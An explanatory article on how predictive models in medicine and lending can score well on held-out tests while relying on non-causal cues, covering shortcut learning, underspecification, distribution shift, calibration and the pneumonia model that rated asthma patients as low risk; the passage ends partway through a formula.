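# Detecting When a Deployed Model Succeeds for Non-Causal Reasons Before Institutions Rely on It

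## How a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

A predictive model is a rule that turns information about a case into an estimate of something not yet known. A hospital might use one to estimate the chance that a patient has pneumonia, and a lender might use one to estimate the chance that a loan will default. Usually a computer program fits the model to past cases with recorded outcomes. Hospitals and lenders then judge it mostly by how often its estimates agreed with what happened.

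A model can predict an outcome from signs of the outcome itself, such as the shadow of pneumonia on a lung, or from cues that merely accompany the outcome in the available data. For example, an X-ray image can reveal which machine took it, and if a hospital sends its sickest patients to one machine, the choice of machine also predicts illness. A model that relies on this cue will be accurate as long as the hospital keeps assigning patients this way. Standard ways of building and testing models do little to expose the problem.

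### Training and testing

Training fits a rule to known outcomes. The program starts with a rule that guesses badly, compares the guesses with the outcomes and adjusts the rule to reduce the errors, many thousands of times over. Given 10,000 old X-rays, each with a diagnosis attached, it will use whatever features of the images best separate the ill from the healthy, whether those features come from the patients' lungs or the X-ray machines.

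A model can also memorise its training cases. To guard against this, developers use a held-out test, in which they set aside some cases at random before training, say 2,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, and score the finished model on them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this test as a kind of contract that covers the model's average performance only on future data from the same source.

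*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to go by position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test (go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no number of further pictures with the same layout could have shown which one the network had learned.

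Moving the shapes produced a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. Buying a new scanner causes one at a hospital, and so does accepting applicants a lender used to turn away. Developers check for the effects of such shifts through external validation, which tests the model on data from an institution that did not supply the training data. For example, developers in one city might run their pneumonia model on X-rays from another city.

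Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the illness a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AUROC for 104 models of cardiovascular risk was 0.76 on the developers' own data and 0.64 at external validation. About a third of that fall arose because the new patients resembled one another more closely, which makes any group harder to rank, so a fall of this kind does not by itself prove that a model relied on bad cues. The paper also calls a single external test a "snapshot" of one place at one time.

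The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk, so doubling every risk estimate would leave it unchanged. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 of the loans to which it gives a 5% chance of default should default. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham. Their AUROCs were nearly the same in a test on 2 million patients (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated the risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206.

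Published studies often evaluate a model only on a held-out test set. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large ready-made models to medical images in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*. They could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of the studies, and 1.4% reported any evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

### A scanner marker, with numbers

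Suppose a hospital has images of 1,000 patients, half of them ill. A real sign of the illness is visible in the images of 375 of the 500 ill patients and 125 of the 500 healthy ones, so predicting illness from that sign is right 75% of the time. One of the hospital's scanners also leaves a small stamp in the corner of its images. Doctors send the patients they worry about to that scanner, so the stamp appears on the images of 475 ill patients and 25 healthy ones. Predicting illness from the stamp is right 95% of the time.

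Training will produce a model that relies on the stamp. Suppose a patient has the stamp but not the genuine sign, and the two cues err independently. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of illness are even. The stamp multiplies them by 19 (95 to 5), and the missing sign divides them by 3 (75 to 25), which leaves odds of about 6.3 to 1, or an 86% chance of illness. Because the stamp outweighs the genuine sign whenever the two disagree, the rule with the fewest errors gives the same yes-or-no answers as the stamp alone, and the genuine sign only adjusts the probabilities.

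| Where the model runs | Correct when following the marker | Correct when following the genuine sign |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test at the training hospital | 95% | 75% |
| Hospital where the marker is unrelated to illness | 50% | 75% |
| Hospital where the link is reversed | 5% | 75% |

The middle row could describe a hospital that uses whichever scanner is free. Both accuracy and calibration fail there, because a model that relies on the stamp alone still gives stamped patients a 95% chance of illness when only half of them are ill. In the last row, the stamping scanner handles routine check-ups, and the model does far worse than chance. A buyer who saw only the held-out results would prefer the marker model, because it scores 20 points higher on them.

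In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so that predictions based on the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time, and coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one batch of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. The network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network that saw only grey images scored about 73% on both.

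### Links in the data and links a model uses

The link between the stamp and illness is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and an outcome that holds in some data but not under the conditions where the model must work. This correlation exists in the hospital's files whether or not anyone trains a model on them. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model uses and that relies on a spurious correlation. Finding the correlation is therefore a reason to test the model, but not evidence enough that the model uses a shortcut.

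Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model to detect hip fractures on 17,587 X-rays and obtained an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out test set. They also found that a network could identify the scanner model from the image almost without error. To test whether the fracture model depended on such information, they compared the 207 fracture images in the test set with images from patients of similar age, sex, body mass, pain and history of falls, and the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on scanner, order priority and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, which was not measurably better than chance.

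The same researchers applied the procedure to an earlier hip-fracture model by William Gale and colleagues. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model's data included fewer variables to match on, so the check was weaker, but the model's accuracy did not depend on any association between those variables and fracture.

Showing that a model encodes the suspect information does not prove that the model relies on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, examined a skin-disease model trained on data in which acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients. The model encoded a good deal of information about age and missed acne more often in older patients, which suggested that it was using age as a shortcut. To test this, the researchers trained many versions that encoded more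 or less age information and checked whether the gap in errors between ages changed with it. They found no significant relation, so the missed cases may have another cause, though the test could have failed to detect a weak shortcut.

Results like these apply only to the trained model that was tested, because the same training process can produce many models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere. This is called underspecification. The origin of a cue also matters. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Such ink is a form of label leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs include information that exists only because someone already suspects the outcome.

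### Cues that cause nothing and still work

A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Forecasters are right to use it anyway, because the link holds in every town and season where they work. The link fails when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, because the reading then falls even under a clear sky. A cue is causal if it helps bring about the outcome, and stable if its link with the outcome survives the changes expected in use. Anyone deciding whether to trust a model needs its cues to be stable, and causation is one reason to expect that they will be.

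In theory, a model built on the direct causes of an outcome has the best worst-case performance if the inputs can change in any way while the mechanism behind the outcome stays fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues build on this idea. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested it on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained some models on only the inputs that are probably causes of the outcome and others on every available input, then scored both kinds on groups absent from the training data. The models with every input did better on the new groups in all 16 tasks. Even adding consequences of the outcome to the causes helped. In the diabetes task, these included high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely.

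The finding is consistent with the theory, because a causal model protects against very large changes and the changes in these datasets were apparently too mild for that protection to outweigh the lost accuracy. In the scanner example, similarly, following the marker beats following the genuine sign at any hospital where the marker is right more than 75% of the time, so the marker's link with illness has to weaken by 20 points before the sign becomes the better guide. *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, adds that non-causal inputs can help by standing in for causes nobody measured. In its experiments, a boosted-tree model scored 69.9% in new settings with only causal inputs and 77.0% with all inputs. This evidence suggests that removing every non-causal input would often make a model worse, but it does not cover abrupt changes such as a hospital reassigning its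 scanners overnight.

A cue must also keep predicting the outcome after the model is deployed, when decisions based on the model's predictions can change that outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Conversely, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a model that gives lower risk estimates leads to cheaper loans, which some borrowers who used to look risky can then repay. In medicine, a correct warning may prompt a treatment that prevents the predicted event, and the warning is then counted as an error.

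Retraining on fresh data does not remove a model's influence on the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case where the chance of an outcome depends partly on the score itself. With illustrative numbers in their formula, the chance is 70% without feedback and rises by a quarter of a point for each point the score is above 50%. The first model predicts 70%, and 75% of the cases have the outcome. The retrained model predicts 75%, and 76.25% have it. With further retraining, the prediction settles at about 76.7%, where it matches the outcome rate. The model is then perfectly calibrated, but its own use has produced almost 7 points of the risk it predicts.

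### Reliance and the length of the record

An institution relies on a model when its decisions, staffing, prices or capital depend on the model's output and are hard to reverse. A hospital reaches this point gradually. At first, a doctor considers the score alongside other information. Later, the hospital schedules nurses by the number of alerts, drops the manual check that the score replaced, and trains new staff who have never worked without the score. A lender relies on a model once it uses the score to decide who gets a loan and at what rate, and has set aside capital for the losses the model predicts. The lender can switch the model off quickly, but existing loans keep their terms for years.

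A long run of good results does not by itself justify this step, though managers often think it does. More cases make the accuracy estimate more precise. An observed accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 patients and about 0.14 with 100,000. But both samples measure accuracy only at the training hospital under its present habits. A model that reads the stamp would produce the same record there as one that has found a real and equally accurate sign of disease, so even a much longer record would not be evidence for one explanation over the other. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that very large training datasets still contain systematic biases, and usually many opportunities for shortcuts.

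Even when conditions do change, people may be watching the wrong metric. Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper on validation describes how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A surgeon who used the score to rank patients would have noticed little, but by the end of the period, one who quoted it to patients as their chance of dying would have overstated the risk by a factor of almost three on average.

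A record is valuable for the variety of conditions it covers. In the experiment with coloured digits, colour matched the label in 80% of one training batch and 90% of the other, while shape matched it in 75% of both. The link between colour and label was therefore visibly unstable before it reversed. Developers routinely lose such evidence when they pool and shuffle their data, because shuffling gives the training and test sets the same mixture of sources. They can keep it by scoring the model separately for each scanner, ward or year, if someone has recorded where each case came from.

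## Google's test of identically trained models

Training the same kind of model twice on the same data usually produces two different models, because each run starts from random internal settings and goes through the cases in random order. An arbitrary number called the random seed determines both. Developers tend to treat the resulting models as interchangeable if their scores on held-out data agree. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues, a team of 40 researchers led from Google, tested that assumption. They built sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices of this kind and compared their behaviour on tests beyond the usual held-out data.

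Google's researchers were looking for underspecification in the pipeline, which is the whole procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can produce models that have equal held-out scores but behave differently. Developers usually want more than a high score. For example, they want a model for eye disease to work with any camera. If neither the training data nor the held-out test enforces that requirement, whether the finished model meets it may depend on the random seed. D'Amour and Heller (2021) stress in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that this can happen in a pipeline with no explicit defect.

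### An epidemic with two possible peaks

The paper illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknowns, β and D. While almost everyone can still catch the disease, each infected person infects β others a day. An infection lasts D days on average, so a fraction 1/D of the infected recover each day. The number of infected people therefore grows at a rate of β − 1/D a day early in the epidemic. Early case counts determine this difference, but many pairs of β and D give the same value.

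Two such pairs are β = 0.5 with D = 4, and β = 0.35 with D = 10. Both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so cases double about every 2.8 days. In a city of a million people, 10 infected people become roughly 1,480 after 20 days with either pair. A forecaster who fitted the model to some of those days and checked it on the others would find both pairs equally good, and the pair the fitting program returned would depend on its starting point.

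The forecasts separate once the disease begins to run out of people to infect. If s is the share of the population still susceptible and i is the share infected, then s falls by βsi a day and i rises by βsi − i/D. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives i = 1 − s + ln(s)/(βD). Infections peak when new cases equal recoveries, at s = 1/(βD), so the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD).

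| | β = 0.5, D = 4 | β = 0.35, D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth per day | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People each early case infects (βD) | 2 | 3.5 |
| Share still susceptible at the peak | 50% | 29% |
| Share infected at the peak | 15% | 36% |

In the city of a million, that means about 153,000 or 356,000 people ill at once. More early case counts would barely help to choose between these forecasts. Doctors could instead settle the matter by following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious, which would determine D and therefore β.

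### The protocol and its stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same reasoning to working machine-learning pipelines. They trained each pipeline repeatedly, changing only the random seed or a similarly arbitrary choice. They scored every model on the held-out test and confirmed that the scores were practically equal. If one model had been clearly better, a developer could simply have picked it. Next they ran all the models through a stress test, which checks one required behaviour, and compared the spread of scores on the two tests. A much wider spread on the stress test means that the behaviour depends on the arbitrary choice made in training.

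The Google researchers used three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides ordinary test cases by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and scores the model on each group. A shifted test scores the model on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred photographs or images from a new camera. A contrastive test changes one detail of a case, such as by replacing "he" with "she" in a sentence, and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

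Stratified tests need no new cases, only a record of which group each case belongs to, but some groups may be too small to score precisely. Shifted tests most closely resemble moving a product to a new site, but a fall in accuracy does not by itself identify the cue responsible. Contrastive tests isolate a cue if the tester can alter it believably. It is easy to change the hour on a blood test, but much harder to redraw an X-ray as another scanner would have taken it.

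### What the seed changed

The largest image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each recognised about 75.9% of the ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested the models on versions of those photographs with pixelation, motion blur, or altered contrast or brightness. D'Amour and Heller report that on some of these sets, accuracy varied between models by orders of magnitude more than on the clean photographs. Models that did better than others on one type of corruption did not reliably do better on another.

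A ratio of this kind can exaggerate the problem because the spread on clean photographs was tiny. If models differ by 0.1 percentage points on clean images and by 2 points on blurred ones, the ratio is 20, but a 2-point difference may not matter to the buyer. The experiment shows that models with nearly the same score on the ordinary test can perform differently on damaged images, though how much harm this causes depends on how the model is used.

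The medical experiments involve changes that clinics face. The researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. On images from a camera type absent from the training data, the models' scores varied more than would be expected from their held-out results. In a set of models for skin conditions, overall accuracy was stable across random seeds, but accuracy within particular skin types varied. D'Amour and Heller describe both pipelines as research precursors to medical products, and for this study the team validated them only on randomly held-out cases. The results are therefore evidence of a weakness in that form of validation, not of faults in equipment on sale, which has to pass further checks.

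D'Amour and colleagues also tested polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a pipeline can pick any one of a cluster to represent the rest. The team built 1,000 scores that differed in these picks rather than in their random seeds, and ranked them by performance in two populations, the one that had supplied the training data and another. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because ranking scores that perform almost equally well is partly noise. But a developer choosing among the 1,000 would have had no better information, and the best score in the first population would have been close to a random pick for the second.

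The last of the medical cases concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Fifteen models, developed on the records of 703,782 patients, predicted it from physiological signals, such as blood chemistry, and from traces of hospital routine, such as the time of day and which laboratory tests a doctor had ordered. The researchers altered the time of day and the choice of tests in the records, ran the models again, and found that models with similar held-out scores depended on those traces to different degrees. A hospital that moved its routine blood tests from morning to evening might therefore see one model deteriorate while another performed about as well as before, and it could not have predicted this difference from the original scores.

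The team found the same pattern in language models based on BERT, a text-processing network that Google released in 2018. Some models relied more heavily than others on associations between gender and occupation, depending on the seed.

### Structural failure and underspecified failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, which can also make a model fail in a new place. In a structural failure, the model with the best possible held-out score has to use the bad cue. The scanner stamp described earlier is an example because it is 20 points more accurate than the genuine sign at the training hospital, so any procedure that rewards accuracy will favour it. In an underspecified failure, a sound model would score just as well as the unsound one, but training may not produce it. The network that sorted stars from moons by position failed this way, since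 sorting by shape would have earned the same perfect score.

A small change turns the scanner example from one kind into the other. Suppose the stamp, like the genuine sign, is right 75% of the time, and the two err independently. Both are then right in 56.25% of cases, both are wrong in 6.25%, and they disagree in the remaining 37.5%. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a model that follows the stamp, follows the sign or chooses between them at random will be 75% accurate overall. At a hospital where the stamp is unrelated to illness, only the model that follows the sign will still be 75% accurate.

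In the Google protocol, the spread of stress-test scores can't reveal a flaw that all the models share. If a hospital's data favour the stamp by 20 points, fifty training runs will produce fifty models that follow it. Their stress-test scores will all be about equally poor, so the spread will be narrow. A tester has to check the average score as well as the spread.

The type of failure also affects the remedy. Removing a structural shortcut requires either collecting data in which the cue no longer helps or accepting a lower held-out score. Repairing an underspecified pipeline need not lower that score, because a sound model with an equal score already exists. A developer can train several models and keep one that passes the stress tests, or change the training to favour sound models. D'Amour and Heller suggest data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training cases), pretraining on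 other data and building in causal knowledge. A hospital that has bought one finished model can discover that it fails a stress test but usually cannot tell which type of failure it has, since only the vendor can retrain the model and see whether the fault recurs.

### Does a better held-out score carry over?

A large body of evidence suggests that held-out scores are usually a good guide to performance on other data, even though equal scores can hide large differences. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, on both held-out and shifted test sets. The two accuracies usually rose together in a very regular pattern. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs, held-out accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected set (an R²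 of 0.997). For 162 models that classified satellite images, the figure was 98.4%, even though the shifted images came from later years and the researchers scored each model on its worst region. The figure was lower for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, at 88.1% for pretrained models and 53.6% for models trained from scratch.

These relations are straight lines only when each accuracy is converted into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a slope of 0.7, which Miller and colleagues used in a simulation, a model with 95% held-out accuracy would score 87.5% on shifted data, and one with 99% would score 94.8%. The held-out score then overstates performance on shifted data but still ranks the models correctly.

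This is compatible with the Google results because Miller and colleagues included both weak and strong models, while D'Amour and colleagues compared nearly identical ones. Suppose accuracy on shifted data varies across a mixed collection with a standard deviation of 15 points, while models with the same held-out score still differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 point. R² is then 1 − 1/225, or about 0.996. A hospital can rely on such a line to discard weak candidates, but not to choose between two finalists with equal scores.

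The linear relationship between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy on new data can also disappear, as it did in the experiment most like a hospital purchase. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for breast-cancer tissue in microscope images, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on held-out slides, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained when the researchers averaged ten training runs of each design, so the choice of design mattered as well as the random seed. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it.

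Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when models' accuracies before and after a shift should fall on a line. In their mathematical model, the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to anything the models have learned. With many thousands of input dimensions, a random direction barely affects the features any one model depends on, so every model's accuracy changes predictably. They note that this pattern can fail if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models. Shortcut failures resemble this case more than the random one, even though nobody has to choose the shift that way. For example, when a hospital reassigns its scanners, the change affects the very cue that a stamp-reading model uses.

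Teney, Oh and colleagues later reported several real datasets where models with higher held-out scores did worse on shifted data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). In such cases, a researcher who selects models by held-out score will miss the ones that do best on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one set of conditions that produces this pattern: some training labels are wrong, the data contain many features irrelevant to the task, and the model memorises the wrong labels.

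Averaging over a whole test set can also mask the reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged outline of the heart and central chest.

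Both correlations can hold at once. In an invented example, a better-scoring model loses 3 points of accuracy on 77% of the images and gains 20 points on the rest, so its overall accuracy rises by about 2.3 points. Salaudeen and colleagues found their subset by a computer search through 71,000 images, but they evaluated it with models that had played no part in the search. Neither random subsets nor the most frequently misclassified images showed the same reversal. These checks address the objection that such a search will always turn up some awkward subset. They also found that the size of such subsets varied a great deal. In a set of drawings and photographs of objects, the method could reverse the relation for only 6% of the images.

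An earlier paper, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), questions whether benchmarks with a clean line can test for spurious correlations at all. If the new data leave a misleading cue intact, a model that uses the cue will score well on both sets and the line will look reassuring. Passing one shifted test also may not predict success on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) followed language models through fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and statistically removed the effect of the held-out score. After that adjustment, results on two shifted test sets could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another. Someone who needs a model to cope with both a new camera and a new group of patients therefore has to test for both.

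### Larger and pretrained models

Most networks in the 2020 study were small by later standards, and developers now commonly fine-tune a large pretrained model. D'Amour and colleagues had already tried this with an image model pretrained on 300 million pictures. Changing the seed only at the fine-tuning stage produced a similar pattern of variation on corrupted images.

Results for language models are mixed, but larger models appear to agree more across random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 complete training runs for studying differences between seeds, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the word predictions of models with different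 seeds differed during training. The predictions first converged and then diverged sharply. Those of larger models slowly converged again, but those of smaller models never did. Models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that an average over all words can understate disagreement about unusual cases.

For some skills, whether a network succeeds or fails depends on its random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that handled the longer sums and a group that did not. Single-layer networks all failed on the longer sums, despite perfect accuracy at the lengths they had trained on.

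The same researchers then took Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, reset the upper layers at random 80 times, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. Some scored near zero because they never learned the required answer format, and others reached 25%, the rate for guessing, or better. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored roughly 25% or better, but they showed the same split when the mixture contained fewer questions. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links these sudden gains to the moment when a network learns which earlier words to attend to for a given task. The timing of that moment also varies with the seed.

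Larger models therefore seem to acquire a given skill more reliably, while chance comes to affect the skills at the edge of what they can learn. The evidence comes only from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, because training one of those dozens of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues reset only the upper layers for the same reason.

Predictions for individuals may vary even when overall scores are stable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained language models on standard tasks with different seeds and found substantial variation in both the scores and the answers to particular questions. It also cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, which found that more than half handled seeds questionably, including 24 that used a single fixed seed. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025)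 reports that models with statistically indistinguishable performance made conflicting predictions for the same patient, though models with greater capacity disagreed less because they were more accurate. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) adds that changes in decisions become rarer with more training data and cluster around treatment thresholds, so the choice of seed most affects borderline patients.

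### Credit scoring

Credit models can also differ in their details while performing about equally well overall. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers would default the following month. The models used boosted decision trees, a common method in lending, and differed only in the random seed. Their AUROCs were all between 0.774 and 0.781, so a lender relying on this usual measure could have used any of them.

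Lin and Wang then applied SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, and ranked the inputs by their total contribution in each model. Whether an input held nearly the same rank in all 100 models depended on how important it was. This has legal consequences in the United States, where lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. If the stated reason depends on an input whose rank varies with the seed, retraining could change the explanation even if nothing about the applicant changed.

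Retraining can also change the model's decision. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on tables of data, including a German credit dataset, and found that models with comparable accuracy gave conflicting predictions for the same applicant. A confident prediction did not guarantee agreement. Because retraining a large model many times is expensive, they propose a check that needs only one trained model. It makes small random changes to the model's internal representation of an applicant, averages the resulting predictions, and subtracts the average amount by which they differ from the original prediction. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying. If four nearby points yield 90%, 50%, 95% and 45%, the average is 70% and the average difference is 22.5 points,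 for a stability score of 0.475. If all four yield 88%, the score is 0.86. They found that this score predicted agreement among retrained models better than confidence alone.

Large datasets do not necessarily narrow the choice of model. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) compared candidate models on nine public credit datasets and found that, depending on the dataset, 45% to 100% of them performed nearly as well as the best. The share was 100% on the largest dataset, which had 251,503 records.

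The evidence from credit is weaker for the other half of the Google finding, that models with equal scores perform differently when conditions change. Lin and Wang's data cover a single six-month period in 2005, and Hamman and colleagues compared their models on ordinary test cases. Neither study shows how models that looked alike beforehand would perform in a recession. A lender with older records could find out by training the same pipeline with several seeds on loans from a calm period, then testing every version on all the loans issued in a later period.

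## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Medical records show how patients fared under the treatment they received. A model trained on those records can rate patients as low risk when they did well because of good treatment. This becomes dangerous once the model helps decide who gets that treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a well-known example from a mid-1990s pneumonia project.

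### The project and its models

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project, based at the University of Pittsburgh, aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. A model would estimate each patient's risk of death. Doctors would then admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. All were inpatients at one of 78 hospitals in the United States, and about 11% had died. The records covered 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers mainly measured the death rate among patients predicted to survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model rated as lowest risk, fewer than 1.5% died.

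A second dataset covered 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. The best neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs. This gap, which Caruana and colleagues cite as evidence of the network's advantage, overstates how much worse readable models perform. Logistic regression reached 0.83 when trained on fewer of the same cases, and a model made of readable rules reached 0.85. On the larger dataset, the network led logistic regression by only about 0.02.

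### A rule that was true in the data

The rule-learning program produced rules that a doctor could check. One rule, from *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), rates patients as low risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. According to Caruana and colleagues, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

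Asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern again when they trained a new model on the 14,199 hospital patients, so the pattern is well supported. The explanation is less well supported because they don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care.

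Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. Without intensive care, 20 of the asthma patients would die, but all 100 receive it and only 5 die. Among the other 900 patients, 90 die. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a 5% death rate for asthma patients and 10% for the rest. If the hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, asthma patients will no longer get intensive care and their death rate will rise to 20%, or 15 more deaths per 100 patients.

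A held-out test would confirm the asthma rule, because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. External validation would also confirm it at any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care. So would a silent trial, because doctors don't see the model's output and would treat patients as before. The link between asthma and survival is a spurious correlation because it fails for patients treated at home. Using the model to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home, causing the distribution shift that breaks the link.

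Cooper and colleagues had stated in 1997 that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They needed this assumption because their records included no one treated at home, and randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have been unethical. The second dataset only partly solved the problem. The neural network would have sent 394 of its 686 test patients home, and only 5 of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues assumed their outcomes would have been the same, and on that basis estimated possible national savings of about $1.5 billion a year.

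### Why the project rejected the neural network

The project team reasoned that if the rule-learning program had found the asthma pattern, the neural networks must have found it too. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing asthma from its inputs or retraining it without asthma patients, but they worried about errors they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one could have seen this by looking at the network. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but as a single weight that someone could set to zero or make positive.

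Caruana and colleagues do not report testing whether the networks used asthma in this way. A contrastive test could have settled this by changing "asthma" to "no asthma" in each record and checking whether the predicted risk rose. The team could have repeated the test for each of the 46 inputs, although checking every pair would have required 1,035 tests. A doctor would still have had to judge which results were medically wrong.

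### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with generalized additive models, which give each input its own separate contribution to the prediction. For a patient with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and a predicted risk of death p, the model has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

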